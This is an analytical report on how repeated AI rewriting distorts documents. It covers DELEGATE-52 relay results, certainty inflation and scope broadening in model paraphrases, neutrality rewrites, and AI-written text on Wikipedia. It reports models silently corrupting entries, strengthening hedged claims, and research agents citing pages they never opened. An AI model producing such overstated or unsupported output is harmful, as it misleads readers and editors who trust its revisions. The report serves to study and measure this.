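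Deletion made up 70 to 73 percent of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, two of the weaker models, but 22 to 27 percent for the two Claude 4.6 models. So the stronger models mostly kept the right number of entries but got some of them wrong.

The method can misclassify damage. If a model drops one payment and invents another, the number of entries stays the same, so the whole error counts as corruption. In a second analysis, the researchers labelled individual failures by type instead of counting elements. Deletion then made up 28 percent of failures for Claude 4.6 Opus and 43 percent for GPT 4o. This difference is in the same direction as in the first analysis but much smaller. The safest conclusion is that corruption makes up a larger share of the damage from stronger models, though how much larger depends on the counting method.

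A treasurer would probably notice if a ledger came back at half its length, but might well miss three wrong amounts in a ledger with the right number of payments. VentureBeat concludes that the strongest models' errors are much harder for a person to detect. This seems likely, but nobody in the experiment tried to detect them.

### Longer documents and irrelevant files

Laban and colleagues also tested GPT 5.4 on documents of different lengths. They took one document of about 10,000 tokens from each of five fields, cut each one down to five smaller sizes, and used the same edits at every size.

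| Document length | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| 4,000 tokens | 94.1 | 79.0 |
| 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 59.9 |

Since the score fell as ledgers got longer, GPT 5.4 must have made more mistakes per entry in the longer ones. The score is a share of the content, so at a constant rate of mistakes per entry, a long ledger would contain more mistakes in total but score the same as a short one.

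The gap between the shortest and longest documents grew from 7 points to 32, which Laban and colleagues describe as snowballing harm from length. But the gap would grow even if length did no more harm in later edits than in the first. If each size had kept the same proportion of its score in every round trip as in its first, the shortest documents would have ended at about 76 and the longest at 35, an even wider gap of 41 points.

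Distractor files did more harm over a long relay than the first round trip suggested, at least for GPT 5.4. After one round trip, it scored 94.7 without them and 94.3 with them. Compounded over ten round trips, that difference would produce a gap of about 2 points, but the actual gap was 6 (77.8 against 71.5). Removing the distractors raised the final scores of the four models in this test by 3 to 8 points. GPT 4.1 also improved, even though it had scored slightly worse without them after the first round trip. These results are relevant to retrieval systems, which search a collection and give the model whatever seems relevant. VentureBeat reports that Laban recommends testing such systems over many steps, because a single step understates the harm that irrelevant documents do.

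### From ten round trips to fifty

GPT 5.4 kept 94.3 percent of the content in the first round trip. If it kept the same proportion of what remained each time, the share left after n round trips would be 0.943ⁿ. That would be about 56 percent after ten round trips and about 5 percent after fifty.

| Interactions | Round trips | Prediction with constant loss | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
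| 10 | 5 | 74.6 | 79.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 55.6 | 71.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 23.1 | 66.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 5.3 | 58.7 |

The last two observed scores come from a separate, longer relay, in which the score was 72.9 after 20 interactions. From that point to the end of the relay, GPT 5.4 lost only about 0.5 percent of the remaining content per round trip, roughly a tenth of what it lost in the first round trip.

But the losses didn't plateau for any of the four models that Laban and colleagues ran through the longer relay. GPT 4.1, the weakest of the four, was down to 33.3 after 100 interactions. In the summaries of the library article in the previous section, by contrast, the number of surviving details barely changed after the first twenty steps.

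### Why the loss slows

The constant-loss calculation takes each new loss from the content that remains, so the fact that content can't disappear twice doesn't explain the slowing.

The best-supported one is repetition. An environment has only five to ten tasks, so a relay of fifty round trips uses each one at least five times. Laban and colleagues tested the effect by comparing relays that repeated one task throughout with the usual rotation. After 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 scored 87.1 with a single repeated task and 66.9 with rotating ones. The other three models tested had gaps of 18 to 23 points. With a single task, nearly half of GPT 5.4's total loss came in the first round trip. The researchers think that a model settles into a stable cycle when the task stays the same, and that each new kind of edit introduces its own kinds of error.

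This experiment also helps answer whether facts are as sensitive as tone to a change of instruction, which the library chains left open. In DELEGATE-52, changing the instruction did far more damage than repeating it.

The loss slowed before many tasks had repeated, so repetition can't fully explain the slowdown. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7, 5.0, 3.9, 3.4 and 2.6 points in its first five round trips. If it had lost the same proportion each time, it would have lost 4.5 points in the fifth.

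Differences between documents might explain part of the gap between the observed scores and the constant-loss prediction, though this is conjecture. If 60 percent of documents survived every round trip unharmed and the other 40 percent lost 14.25 percent of their remaining content each time, the average after one round trip would be 94.3, as it was for GPT 5.4. It would be 69 after ten round trips and 60 after fifty, much closer to the observed scores than the constant-loss prediction is. The fragile documents would lose most of their content early, and after that the average would depend mainly on the robust ones. These proportions are invented to fit the scores, and the real scores were still falling at the end, so presumably no large group of documents is completely safe.

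The critical failures give this idea some support. In the first round trip, 14 percent of GPT 5.4's relays had a critical failure. Among the relays that still had none by the seventh round trip, only about 4 percent per round trip had their first between then and the tenth. These documents had not yet suffered any large loss, so a lack of remaining content can't explain the lower risk. Either they were sturdier from the start or the tasks had become repetitive, and the published averages don't separate the two.

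A third possibility is that rewriting gradually turns a document into something the model can easily reproduce. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) describes a possible parallel, in which GPT-5.5 repeatedly refined 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers. At the ordinary temperature setting, the abstracts had almost stopped changing after two or three rounds on average, and in 56 percent of cases the final round changed nothing. But a model polishing an abstract can leave it alone once it is satisfactory, which it can't do when asked to split a ledger. Nobody has shown that the documents in DELEGATE-52 stop changing in this way.

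If repetition is a large part of the explanation, the slow decline late in the relay understates the losses to expect in documents that keep receiving new kinds of edit. Laban and colleagues expect that losses would have been greater if no task had repeated, but that is also a conjecture, since they didn't write enough tasks to test it.

### Artificial edits and missing safeguards

Half of the interactions in a relay are reversals, which exist only so that a program can score the result. People seldom ask for a reversal, such as putting a split ledger back together, and it may be harder than the edits they do want. The score also can't show whether the damage came from the edit or its reversal, so halving the loss doesn't give a reliable figure for one ordinary edit.

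In another respect, the benchmark is too lenient, because every edit in it must be reversible. Laban and colleagues therefore had to leave out requests such as improving the writing style. The sensor sentence lost its threshold and its hedge after instructions to shorten the text and make it more direct. Those instructions would have been unsuitable too, although people often give them to models. DELEGATE-52 gives good evidence about damage to entries, quantities and structure in precise editing tasks, but hardly any about loss of nuance.

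Nobody checks the document between steps, either. The researchers deliberately left out checks because they wanted to study people who hand over work and trust the result, so the final scores describe unsupervised editing. If a reviewer had caught and undone every critical failure, GPT 5.4's average loss after ten round trips might have been nearer 6 points than 28. This rough estimate assumes a very good reviewer, given how much of the damage from strong models is corruption. The study has no human editors for comparison. Laban told VentureBeat that a person can't be made to forget an edit before reversing it.

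The editing method is also open to criticism, since a careful user would ask for targeted edits rather than a rewrite of the whole document. Laban and colleagues did test a version with tools, and the scores were even lower, but the tools were basic and included no command for replacing a single passage.

In May 2026, the researchers published Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* in response to the attention their paper had attracted. They describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and diagnostic tool, and warn against reading it as a measure of a model's overall capability or user satisfaction. They put the loss for strong models at roughly 19 to 34 percent over 20 interactions, but less than 1 percent on average for Python. They also say that commercial systems can reduce the damage through repeated checking, better coordination of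 the steps, and field-specific tools.

The clarification accurately describes what the experiment measured, and it doesn't change the main result. Microsoft gives no figures for how much the safeguards help, so the note doesn't show that a commercial product would score much better on the same relays.

Safeguards can stop some kinds of damage. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested software that turns an instruction into fixed rules for what a model may change in a particular version of a file, and saves only the exact result it has previewed. The study deliberately introduced faults in 144 editing sessions on documents in LaTeX, a typesetting format, and none reached the saved files. It was mainly concerned with files that change after a model reads them but before it writes to them. The damage in DELEGATE-52 was closer to a different problem, in which a model miscopies an amount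 in a passage it has permission to edit.

### Models released since April 2026

The newest model in the study dates from March 2026, so the scores are not reliable estimates for the models people use at the end of the year. OpenAI's models went from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between the tested versions of GPT 4o and GPT 5.4. Laban told VentureBeat that if progress continued at this rate, models would soon be close to the maximum score. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published DELEGATE-52 scores for later models, so it's unclear whether they have come that close. There also appears to be no independent replication of the April results.

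More recent tests of other kinds suggest that the problem hasn't gone away. *AVCodeEdit* (2026), a benchmark from November, tested GPT-6.1 Sol and two smaller models on editing code for audio and video projects. The models received 50 tasks with three editing goals each, one goal at a time, and each round was followed by checks that material meant to stay the same had done so. By the third round, the models still passed between 88 and 92 percent of the checks they had initially passed. The overall audiovisual quality was slightly higher than when the models received all the goals at once, so the finished video gave little sign of the losses.

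This is evidence of accumulation in a current model, because the checks follow the same project through successive edits. But there were only three rounds, and the checks differ too much from those in DELEGATE-52 to tell whether GPT-6.1 Sol would have done better or worse than GPT 5.4 on a ledger.

*DocOps*, a July 2026 benchmark of agents working on office files, also found that performance fell substantially as tasks required the agent to keep track of more steps. But the difficulty there is in completing one long task, and an agent can fail at that without distortion building up from one revision to the next. The result therefore adds little to the evidence on drift.

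## How does rewriting change certainty, scope and emphasis?

DELEGATE-52 scores a document by its entries, quantities and structure, but a revision can preserve all of these and still change what a reader concludes. Belem and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 research findings to paraphrase. One was that twelve weeks of vitamin D and circuit training "would have positive effects" on abdominal fat in a group of elderly women with diabetes. The paraphrase kept the treatment, duration, patients and outcome, but it changed an expected benefit into a reported one by saying that the programme "significantly reduced" abdominal fat.

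Rewriting can also widen a claim's scope (the people or situations it covers) or shift the emphasis between the two sides of a question. Most of the measurements concern certainty, and only those were made over a chain of revisions.

### Measuring a change in certainty

Suppose that c(x) is the degree of certainty a text x expresses, from 0 to 1. The change made by a rewrite is then

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

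Belem and colleagues define certainty distortion as the share of rewrites that change how certain a claim sounds (δ ≠ 0), and they report increases and decreases separately. Decreases count as distortion because writing that a well-established result "may" hold also misreports it.

Nobody can observe c directly. The researchers first tested existing classifiers, which score each text separately, on sentences they had deliberately made more or less certain. The classifiers detected weakened claims but missed most strengthened ones, apparently because the originals already scored near the top of the scale. GPT-5.4 mini, used as a judge and given both texts together, did much better, identifying 99 of 100 weakened sentences and 91 of 100 strengthened ones.

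The judge was less reliable when certainty had not changed. In 100 pairs written to be equally certain, it reported a rise in certainty in 9 and a fall in 4. This test used an earlier version of the prompt, but it suggests that some of the distortion in the main results is noise, slightly biased towards rises. The comparison with 129 people, described in the first section, supports using the judge to estimate rates over many sentences, though the people agreed only weakly with one another.

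### How often certainty changed

The main experiment used 397 one-sentence findings from research papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Half of the X-ray sentences were chosen because they expressed uncertainty, so the rates don't apply to radiology reports in general. Five models paraphrased the findings and rewrote each one as a sentence for the *New York Times*. They also paraphrased the X-ray sentences and simplified them for patients.

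| Model | Finding, paraphrased | Finding, as news | X-ray sentence, paraphrased | X-ray sentence, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered the certainty of the research findings about equally often, and Llama lowered the certainty of X-ray sentences more often than it raised it.

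Cautious sentences have more room to gain certainty than confident ones, which could produce this imbalance by itself. To check, Belem and colleagues compared the least certain quarter of the sources with the most certain quarter. On research findings, every model except GPT-5.4 nano made 50 to 75 percent of the cautious sentences more certain, while the models made only 20 to 50 percent of the confident ones less certain. Claude and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth of the findings that were already confident. For example, Gemini replaced "show" with "proves" in a finding that a single meal had a lasting impact.

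The news rewrites changed most because Claude and Gemini wrote in the style of science journalism. One paper's studies "provide evidence that" growth factors can make an amputation wound regenerate. Claude wrote that scientists "have discovered" this, while GPT-5.4 nano kept the original phrase. This matters for a wiki because making a technical page readable for the public is a similar change of genre.

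Most of the changes were slight. If only the changes the judge called clear count as distortion, the rates for news rewriting drop to between 4.3 and 15.6 percent. Increases still outnumbered decreases in four of the five models.

Larger models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7 percent of findings when writing them up as news, fewer than Haiku, but the full GPT-5.4 did no better than nano. On X-ray paraphrases, Opus and Haiku performed almost equally well.

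Belem and colleagues also tested whole documents, which are closer to what an editor would give a model. When the five models rewrote and summarized 500 research abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15 to 25 percent of the claims, raising it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. In full X-ray findings, the rate was only 2 to 5 percent. Nobody has checked the document-level judge against human readers, so these figures are less reliable than those for single sentences.

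### Five paraphrases in a row

In the five-step chains mentioned in the first section, Belem and colleagues compared each of a model's successive paraphrases with the original sentence.

For the research findings, the shares that became more certain and less certain both jumped at the first paraphrase and then levelled off. For the X-ray sentences, the share that had become more certain kept growing, by 13 to 20 percentage points between the first paraphrase and the fifth, depending on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 20 percent to 40 percent. The share that had become less certain stayed almost flat, below 15 percent for every model except Llama.

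One sentence originally stated that there "could be" tiny pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs). Rewriting changed this to "may be present" and then to "are present". Each change looks small on its own, as in the sensor example.

The changes also tended to go one way. X-ray sentences that had become less certain than their source were more likely to switch than those that had become more certain, which rarely went back. This is to be expected if a lost hedge, like the lost figure in the earlier discussion of Markov chains, is hard to recover from the current text alone.

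It isn't clear why the two kinds of text differ. Belem and colleagues suggest that the X-ray sentences have more hedges to lose, with 4.84 per 100 words against 1.54 in the research findings. But sentences average about 11 words in the X-ray reports and about 29 in the research findings, so both may have roughly 0.5 hedges per sentence.

The prompts may partly explain why the two kinds of text drifted differently. The prompt for research findings told the model to avoid copying phrases from the source, and the prompt for X-ray sentences did not. A model that has to reword everything would introduce most of the distortion in the first rewrite, while one that is free to keep phrases might replace them a few at a time. This is a guess, since nobody has tested both kinds of text with the same prompt. If it is right, light editing could cause slower drift that continues over more rewrites.

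Fault-finding pages in technical manuals, like X-ray reports, list what a symptom could mean. A technician who reads that a noise *is* a worn bearing may not look for other causes.

### Possible causes

It is not fully known why rewriting can make text sound more certain. Shortening is part of the reason, since qualifying words are easy to cut, and shorter rewrites were more likely to sound certain. But when Belem and colleagues looked only at news rewrites within one word of the original length, several models still raised certainty in about half of them.

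Another possibility is that a model strengthens claims that match what it learned in training. The researchers asked the models how much they agreed with each finding, and the answers had almost no correlation with the changes (about −0.1).

Two explanations remain open. Models may have learned the conventions of each genre, including journalists' habit of dropping caveats. Or training on human ratings of their answers may reward confident ones. Earlier research on question answering found that raters penalised expressions of uncertainty, but it didn't study rewriting.

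### From the people studied to people in general

A revision can keep a claim's certainty the same but extend the claim to people who weren't studied. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten models for three such changes. A statement about particular participants can become a generic (a statement about a whole category without a word like "some" or "most"), a result can move from the past tense to the present, and a description can become a recommendation.

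One abstract reported that aspirin "resulted in" more blood clots than the drug enoxaparin among patients who had a hip or knee replaced. Llama 3.3 wrote that enoxaparin "is more effective". Another abstract said that its results supported the use of the Mediterranean diet for patients who already had heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach.

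Of 100 medical abstracts, the number that gained a broad conclusion they had not contained was 71 for Llama 3.3, 48 for ChatGPT-4o, 29 for DeepSeek and 14 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made most of them worse.)

Tense strongly affects this measure. For the four older models, the number of newly broad summaries equals the number that switched from past to present tense. Some of those switches may be harmless, because people often describe findings in the present tense without meaning to generalize. Whether the wording matters depends on how readers interpret it.

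Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested whether phrasing changes how people judge a finding. Their 432 participants, 240 of whom had a graduate or professional degree, each rated 18 findings on five-point scales. Different versions of the survey stated the same finding as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge. On average, the past tense lowered the rating of how widely a finding applied by 0.36 points and a hedge lowered it by 0.30, which are modest effects. (These averages include 100 sets of ratings from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek.) Psychologists distinguished between generics and the past tense more sharply than laypeople did, so general readers may interpret even a past-tense result fairly broadly.

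Hedged findings also seemed slightly less credible than generic ones, by 0.14 points. An editor who deletes a "may" could therefore make a page sound more authoritative but less accurate.

When asked for the best way to report a typical result, 64 percent of people chose the wording "this study suggests", and only 6 percent chose an unqualified generic statement. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic statement 52 percent of the time. DeepSeek's choices mostly matched people's, so not all models share this preference.

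The most recent evidence on scope comes from research agents, which search the web and write reports with citations. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) compared the conclusions in such reports with the documents they cited. A model judge scored each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5, and the paper counts scores of 3 or more as materially misleading. On the largest of the four question sets, 27 percent of conclusions by GPT-5.6 Sol were materially misleading by this measure, compared with 52 percent by Claude Opus 5.5 and 93 percent by Gemini Deep Research. One report stated that a method for training models across separate institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of uneven data, when the cited work showed only that it helps.

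The rates are approximate, because a human annotator who scored a sample of the claims agreed with the judge on only 62 percent of those it had flagged. The cause may also differ from that in paraphrasing, because the agents often had not read what they cited. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2 percent of the pages it cited and presumably relied on search results for the rest. A single report also doesn't show whether distortion accumulates. In a wiki, the danger is that every later revision starts from an overstated draft.

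### Stance, emphasis and voice

A third kind of change affects the balance of a whole passage. In the experiment with 86 student essays described in the first section, Abdulhai and colleagues could compare the models' revisions with the students' own, because the students had revised the same drafts using the same expert comments.

One student introduced the debate on self-driving cars with four arguments for them and four against, then supported them. When asked for a general improvement, GPT-5 mini kept all four benefits but reduced the objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation. The revision reaches the same conclusion, but it omits opponents' worries about lost income in other industries and about situations in which the car is not equipped to decide.

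The students' own revisions moved their essays' embeddings a little and in various directions. All three models moved them further and in a common direction, even when told to make minimal edits or correct only the grammar. Embeddings reflect style as well as meaning, so the distance alone doesn't show that the arguments changed. But when Abdulhai and colleagues read the essays, they found that the models tended to shift them towards support for the cars.

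In a second experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o mini. Those who used it to write much of their text were 69 percent more likely to take a neutral position than those without access. They found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, yet were just as satisfied with them. However, people chose how much to use the model, and those with weaker opinions may have used it more. The shift towards neutrality also differs from the change in the essays about cars, so the two experiments don't show that models push every text in the same direction.

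An encyclopaedia article should be neutral, but when it describes a critic's position, it has to keep the criticism as strong as the critic made it.

Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent, while the students changed every part of speech by less than 5 percent. This loss of voice matters less in reference documents than in essays, because most manuals are already impersonal. But in a sentence such as "we measured this at 20 °C", readers need the pronoun to know who did the measuring. The models also used more emotional language, both positive and negative, which is even less suitable in a manual or an encyclopaedia than in an essay.

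### How people compare

People inflate findings too. Belem and colleagues cite research suggesting that around 30 percent of scientific findings are stated more strongly when the media report them. They also ran their judge on news sentences that people had written about the same 397 findings. It detected a change in certainty, up or down, in 23.9 percent of these sentences, compared with 44.3 to 75.3 percent for the models.

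As Belem and colleagues say, this is not a controlled comparison. The human writers may have known the context of the study and had other editorial aims, while the models received one sentence and were told to write one sentence. Selection may also have removed the worst human distortions, because the researchers kept only findings whose human news version had scored at least 4 out of 5 for carrying the same information.

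For scope, Peters and Chin-Yee made a better-matched comparison, between model summaries of 100 medical articles and expert summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models. Because this is a ratio of odds, it overstates how much more likely the models were to draw a broad conclusion. If 40 percent of the human summaries had contained one (an invented figure), 76 percent of the model summaries would have, which is not quite double. The digest is also written by experts for other experts, and a university press office might draw broad conclusions more often.

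Retellings have broadened this result too. The paper's abstract restates the odds as "nearly five times more likely" and refers only to human-authored science summaries. Singha Roy and colleagues repeat the phrase in their review of earlier work, without the odds ratio or the name of the digest.

Researchers also overgeneralise their own results. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of papers that evaluate AI, estimates that 52.5 percent of the papers' abstracts generalise from a particular model to AI as a whole. There is no comparable figure for language models, so the estimate shows only that researchers commonly overgeneralise.

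The student essays come closest to a fair test, since people and models worked from the same drafts and comments. But the students knew what they had meant to argue, while the models had to infer it, as a colleague who inherits a page would. No study here measures how well such a colleague would do. Belem and colleagues also know of no experiment that passes claims through a chain of people under a fixed instruction and tracks certainty, so it remains possible that people would also change "could be" to "are".

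## How much AI-written text has entered Wikipedia, and what is wrong with it?

In the experiments so far, researchers knew which versions a model had written. Wikipedia keeps every version of an article, but editors who paste in text from a chatbot usually don't record that they did. Most estimates of how much AI-written text Wikipedia contains therefore rely on detectors, which are programs that judge from the text alone whether a model wrote it.

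### Estimates for new articles

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) made an early estimate in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* by running two detectors on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. One detector, GPTZero, is a commercial product whose method is secret. The other, Binoculars, is open-source and measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, since model-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing.

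To measure false alarms, the researchers ran both detectors on 2,965 articles from before March 2022, when few people wrote with language models. They set the thresholds so that each detector flagged about 1 percent of these older articles. At that threshold, GPTZero flagged 5.36 percent of the new articles. Subtracting the 1 percent of presumed false alarms gives an estimate of 4.36 percent.

This is a lower bound, because detectors also miss some AI-written articles. Let p be the true share of AI-written articles, s the share of those that the detector catches, and e its false-alarm rate. The share it flags is then

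f = p × s + (1 − p) × e

which rearranges to

p = (f − e) / (s − e)

If the detector flags 5.36 percent of articles and its false positive rate is 1 percent, the true share of AI-written articles is 4.4 percent if it catches all of them and 8.9 percent if it catches half. Brooks and colleagues did not estimate what fraction it catches, because they had no articles they knew to be AI-written.

Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) gives more recent figures for students. The organisation brings in about 19 percent of new active editors on the English edition, most of them through university courses, and checks their edits with Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. The share of student text that Pangram flagged was near zero until the launch of ChatGPT, peaked in the spring term of 2025, and then fell to just above 10 percent after the organisation began warning students not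 to paste in text from chatbots.

This share can't be compared with the 4.36 percent for new articles, because most of the flagged text was in exercises and drafts outside the encyclopaedia. The fall may also be limited to students who received the warnings.

New articles are only a small part of Wikipedia. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang et al., 2026) estimated the influence of language models on articles at about 1 percent in certain categories.

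The web as a whole contains more AI-written text than Wikipedia does. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24 percent of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. On the few hundred most central sites, including Wikimedia's, the share was 11.6 percent. They correct for detector errors in more detail than a single subtraction would, because a detector's reliability varies by setting. An open version of Pangram, for example, raised fewer false alarms than Binoculars on government and university sites but more on .com sites.

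### What a detector can establish

Even a detector with few false alarms can't show for certain whether a model wrote a particular article. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, about 18 percent of the articles that GPTZero flagged in August 2024 would have been written by people.

Agreement between two unrelated detectors is stronger evidence. GPTZero and Binoculars both flagged 45 of the new articles. Among the older articles, GPTZero flagged 39 and Binoculars flagged 31, with none in common. Agreement between related detectors is less convincing. Pew Research Center found that two versions of Pangram agreed on 96 percent of web pages, but they would often agree by chance because most pages get no flag from either version. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61. If the two versions flagged similar numbers of pages, these figures imply that both flagged slightly under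 half of the pages that at least one of them flagged.

Pew considers the results suitable for tracking overall trends but warns against using them to judge single pages. English Wikipedia's rules also don't allow speedy deletion based on a high detector score alone, according to a Taiwanese news report on the cleanup, *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026).

The longest practical test of Pangram on Wikipedia also comes from Wiki Education. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, describes running Pangram on student edits from 2015 until the launch of ChatGPT. It classified all of them as human. It did raise false alarms on bibliographies and outlines, which contain little ordinary prose. Six months later, Wiki Education acknowledged that it has no good way to find out how much AI text Pangram misses. (Pangram gave Wiki Education access to its service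 as in-kind support, so this is not a fully independent evaluation.)

AI-text detectors are less accurate on revisions than on whole articles. *TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) tested four ready-made detectors, including Binoculars, on text from GPT-4o. All four were more than 93 percent accurate on articles written from a title alone. On realistic editing tasks, their accuracy fell to between 47 and 73 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent.

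In a second test, with text from six models, the researchers compared Binoculars with two classifiers that they had trained specifically for each task. These are the results for English:

| Editing task | Binoculars | Trained classifiers (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Write the first paragraph of a section | 57.8% | 86.8% |
| Continue a paragraph that a person began | 52.1% | 85.3% |
| Summarise an article for its introduction | 60.4% | 90.9% |
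| Make a biased paragraph neutral | 57.1% | 79.7% |
| Make a biased sentence neutral | 51.9% | 64.0% |

The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and Pangram was not among the detectors. But AI edits are probably hard to detect in general, because a model that revises a sentence keeps much of the human wording. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports a similar difference between AI-written and AI-edited text in a collection that includes Wikipedia pages. The prevalence estimates therefore probably miss many small AI changes to existing text, which are the edits that matter most for cumulative distortion.

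A detector also can't tell whether a text is accurate. Someone has to open the sources.

### Citations that don't support the sentence

Wiki Education ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 3,078 new articles that participants in its programmes had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them, and about half of the organisation's staff spent a month in the summer of 2025 checking the flagged articles.

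The staff had expected invented sources, but found them in only 7 percent of the flagged articles. More than two thirds of the articles failed verification, meaning that they contained plausible sentences citing real, relevant-sounding sources that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed. Such a sentence may still be true, but a reader can't confirm it from the source.

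The article on a beetle, *Estola albosignata*, also had some passages written by a model, with citations to publications in German and French. The publications exist, but they were off topic, and the French one was about a different organism. An editor who only checked that the sources were real would have found nothing wrong, and many readers of English Wikipedia couldn't have read them. 林 reports that WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group that looks for AI-written text, gives the article as an example on its main page.

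These articles date from 2025 or earlier, but people who check AI text still report the same fault. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) summarises a September 2026 panel. Sage Ross, the organisation's technology chief, said there that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to link a particular claim to a particular source. One cause may be that models cite pages they haven't opened, as the research agents in the previous section often did.

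Wiki Education gives no failure rate for articles that Pangram did not flag. New editors who write everything themselves also make citation errors, so the results don't show how much worse the AI-written articles were. The flagged articles also came mainly from newcomers. An experienced editor who drafts with a model and then checks each source might produce a much better article. Brooks and colleagues read the 45 articles that both of their detectors had flagged and found several with good structure and high-quality citations.

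In other articles among the 45, the problems began with the person using the model. Eight advertised a business, a website or something similar, and another eight pushed a point of view. One user edited an existing article to change the outcome of an Albanian conflict from "Mixed Results" to "Victory", deleted the supporting text, and an hour later created a new AI-written article about the conflict.

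According to LaLIST's *Billet : Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026), more than 30,000 references on Wikipedia point to 2,187 French-language news sites that the publication Next has identified as largely AI-generated. A Wikipedia sentence that accurately reflects one of these sources may still be wrong.

Most of these are errors in a first draft, so they are fabrications or misattributions rather than drift. But later revisions can also separate a sentence from its source, as happened to the sensor specification that cited the March bench test. The current version of an article doesn't show which happened, but an editor can find the revision that introduced the sentence and check whether the source supported it then.

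### Rewriting for neutrality

Wikipedia requires articles to have a neutral point of view, and editors often correct a biased sentence by removing a word or two. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze et al., 2024) compared such corrections with those made by language models. The models removed 79 percent of the words that the editors had removed, but they also made many changes that the editors had not, including grammatical ones unrelated to neutrality.

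In an invented example, an article says, "The disastrous law may have raised rents in three cities." An editor would delete "disastrous". A model might return "The law increased rents in several cities", which also removes the bias but drops "may have" and the number of cities. Most of the extra changes in the study were probably less harmful than this, but each one could introduce a distortion that the editor's correction avoids.

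Crowdworkers judged the models' versions more neutral than the editors' in 70 percent of cases and more fluent in 61 percent. A reviewer who checks only whether a sentence sounds neutral would therefore tend to approve the models' versions.

The models were poor at recognising bias. On a set of edits of which half were biased, they classified 64 percent correctly, and some of them labelled too many edits as biased. If an editor asked such a model to find and fix the bias in a whole article, it would probably rewrite some sentences that needed no change.

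These were models from 2024 or earlier, and each rewrite was a single step.

### Translations between language editions

In 2026, 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* reported on the Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit that paid contractors to translate articles with chatbots. The contractors were told to review the output, but Wikipedia editors found translations with swapped sources, new unsourced sentences, and paragraphs that cited unrelated material. The editors restricted some of the contributors.

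WikiVault, a translation tool on Korean Wikipedia, provides much better data because every edit made with it carries a tag in the revision history, which makes detectors unnecessary. The tool uses a language model to translate English articles and adapts their links, citations and templates. A volunteer developed it with support from Wikimedia Korea, and Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026) studied it in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*.

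Between May 2025 and February 2026, only 55 people used WikiVault. They created 7,607 articles with it, or 11.1 percent of all new ones, and their WikiVault edits supplied 27 percent of the text added to the encyclopaedia. Most were experienced editors. One compared WikiVault's output with both the English original and a Google translation, while another usually published first and planned to review later. According to one interviewee, 3,366 articles were still in the category for unreviewed translations, and the community eventually set a daily limit on use of the tool.

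The translations also brought over editorial choices from English Wikipedia. One Korean editor objected to descriptions of athletes as "one of the world's best", which English Wikipedia accepts if there is a source. The same editor had to correct Central Asian names that English Wikipedia spells based on their Russian forms. Someone checking each fact against the English article would find no error in either case, but both choices made the Korean article less suitable for its readers.

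Errors in citations can spread in the same way. An editor told the researchers that using WikiVault means assuming the English sources are reasonably sound, partly because some are hard to get in Korea. If an English sentence cites a source that doesn't support it, the translation will probably repeat the sentence and the citation.

### Small-language editions

Machine-written articles were common in some smaller Wikipedia editions before language models arrived. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of research on automated content, reports that software generated more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions. In the Egyptian Arabic edition, a single user generated over a million articles of disputed quality.

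Much of this text comes from bots that insert data, such as a town's population from a census, into fixed sentences. A bot can copy a wrong figure or leave an old one in place, but it doesn't paraphrase, so it can't gradually drop hedges and conditions as a language model can.

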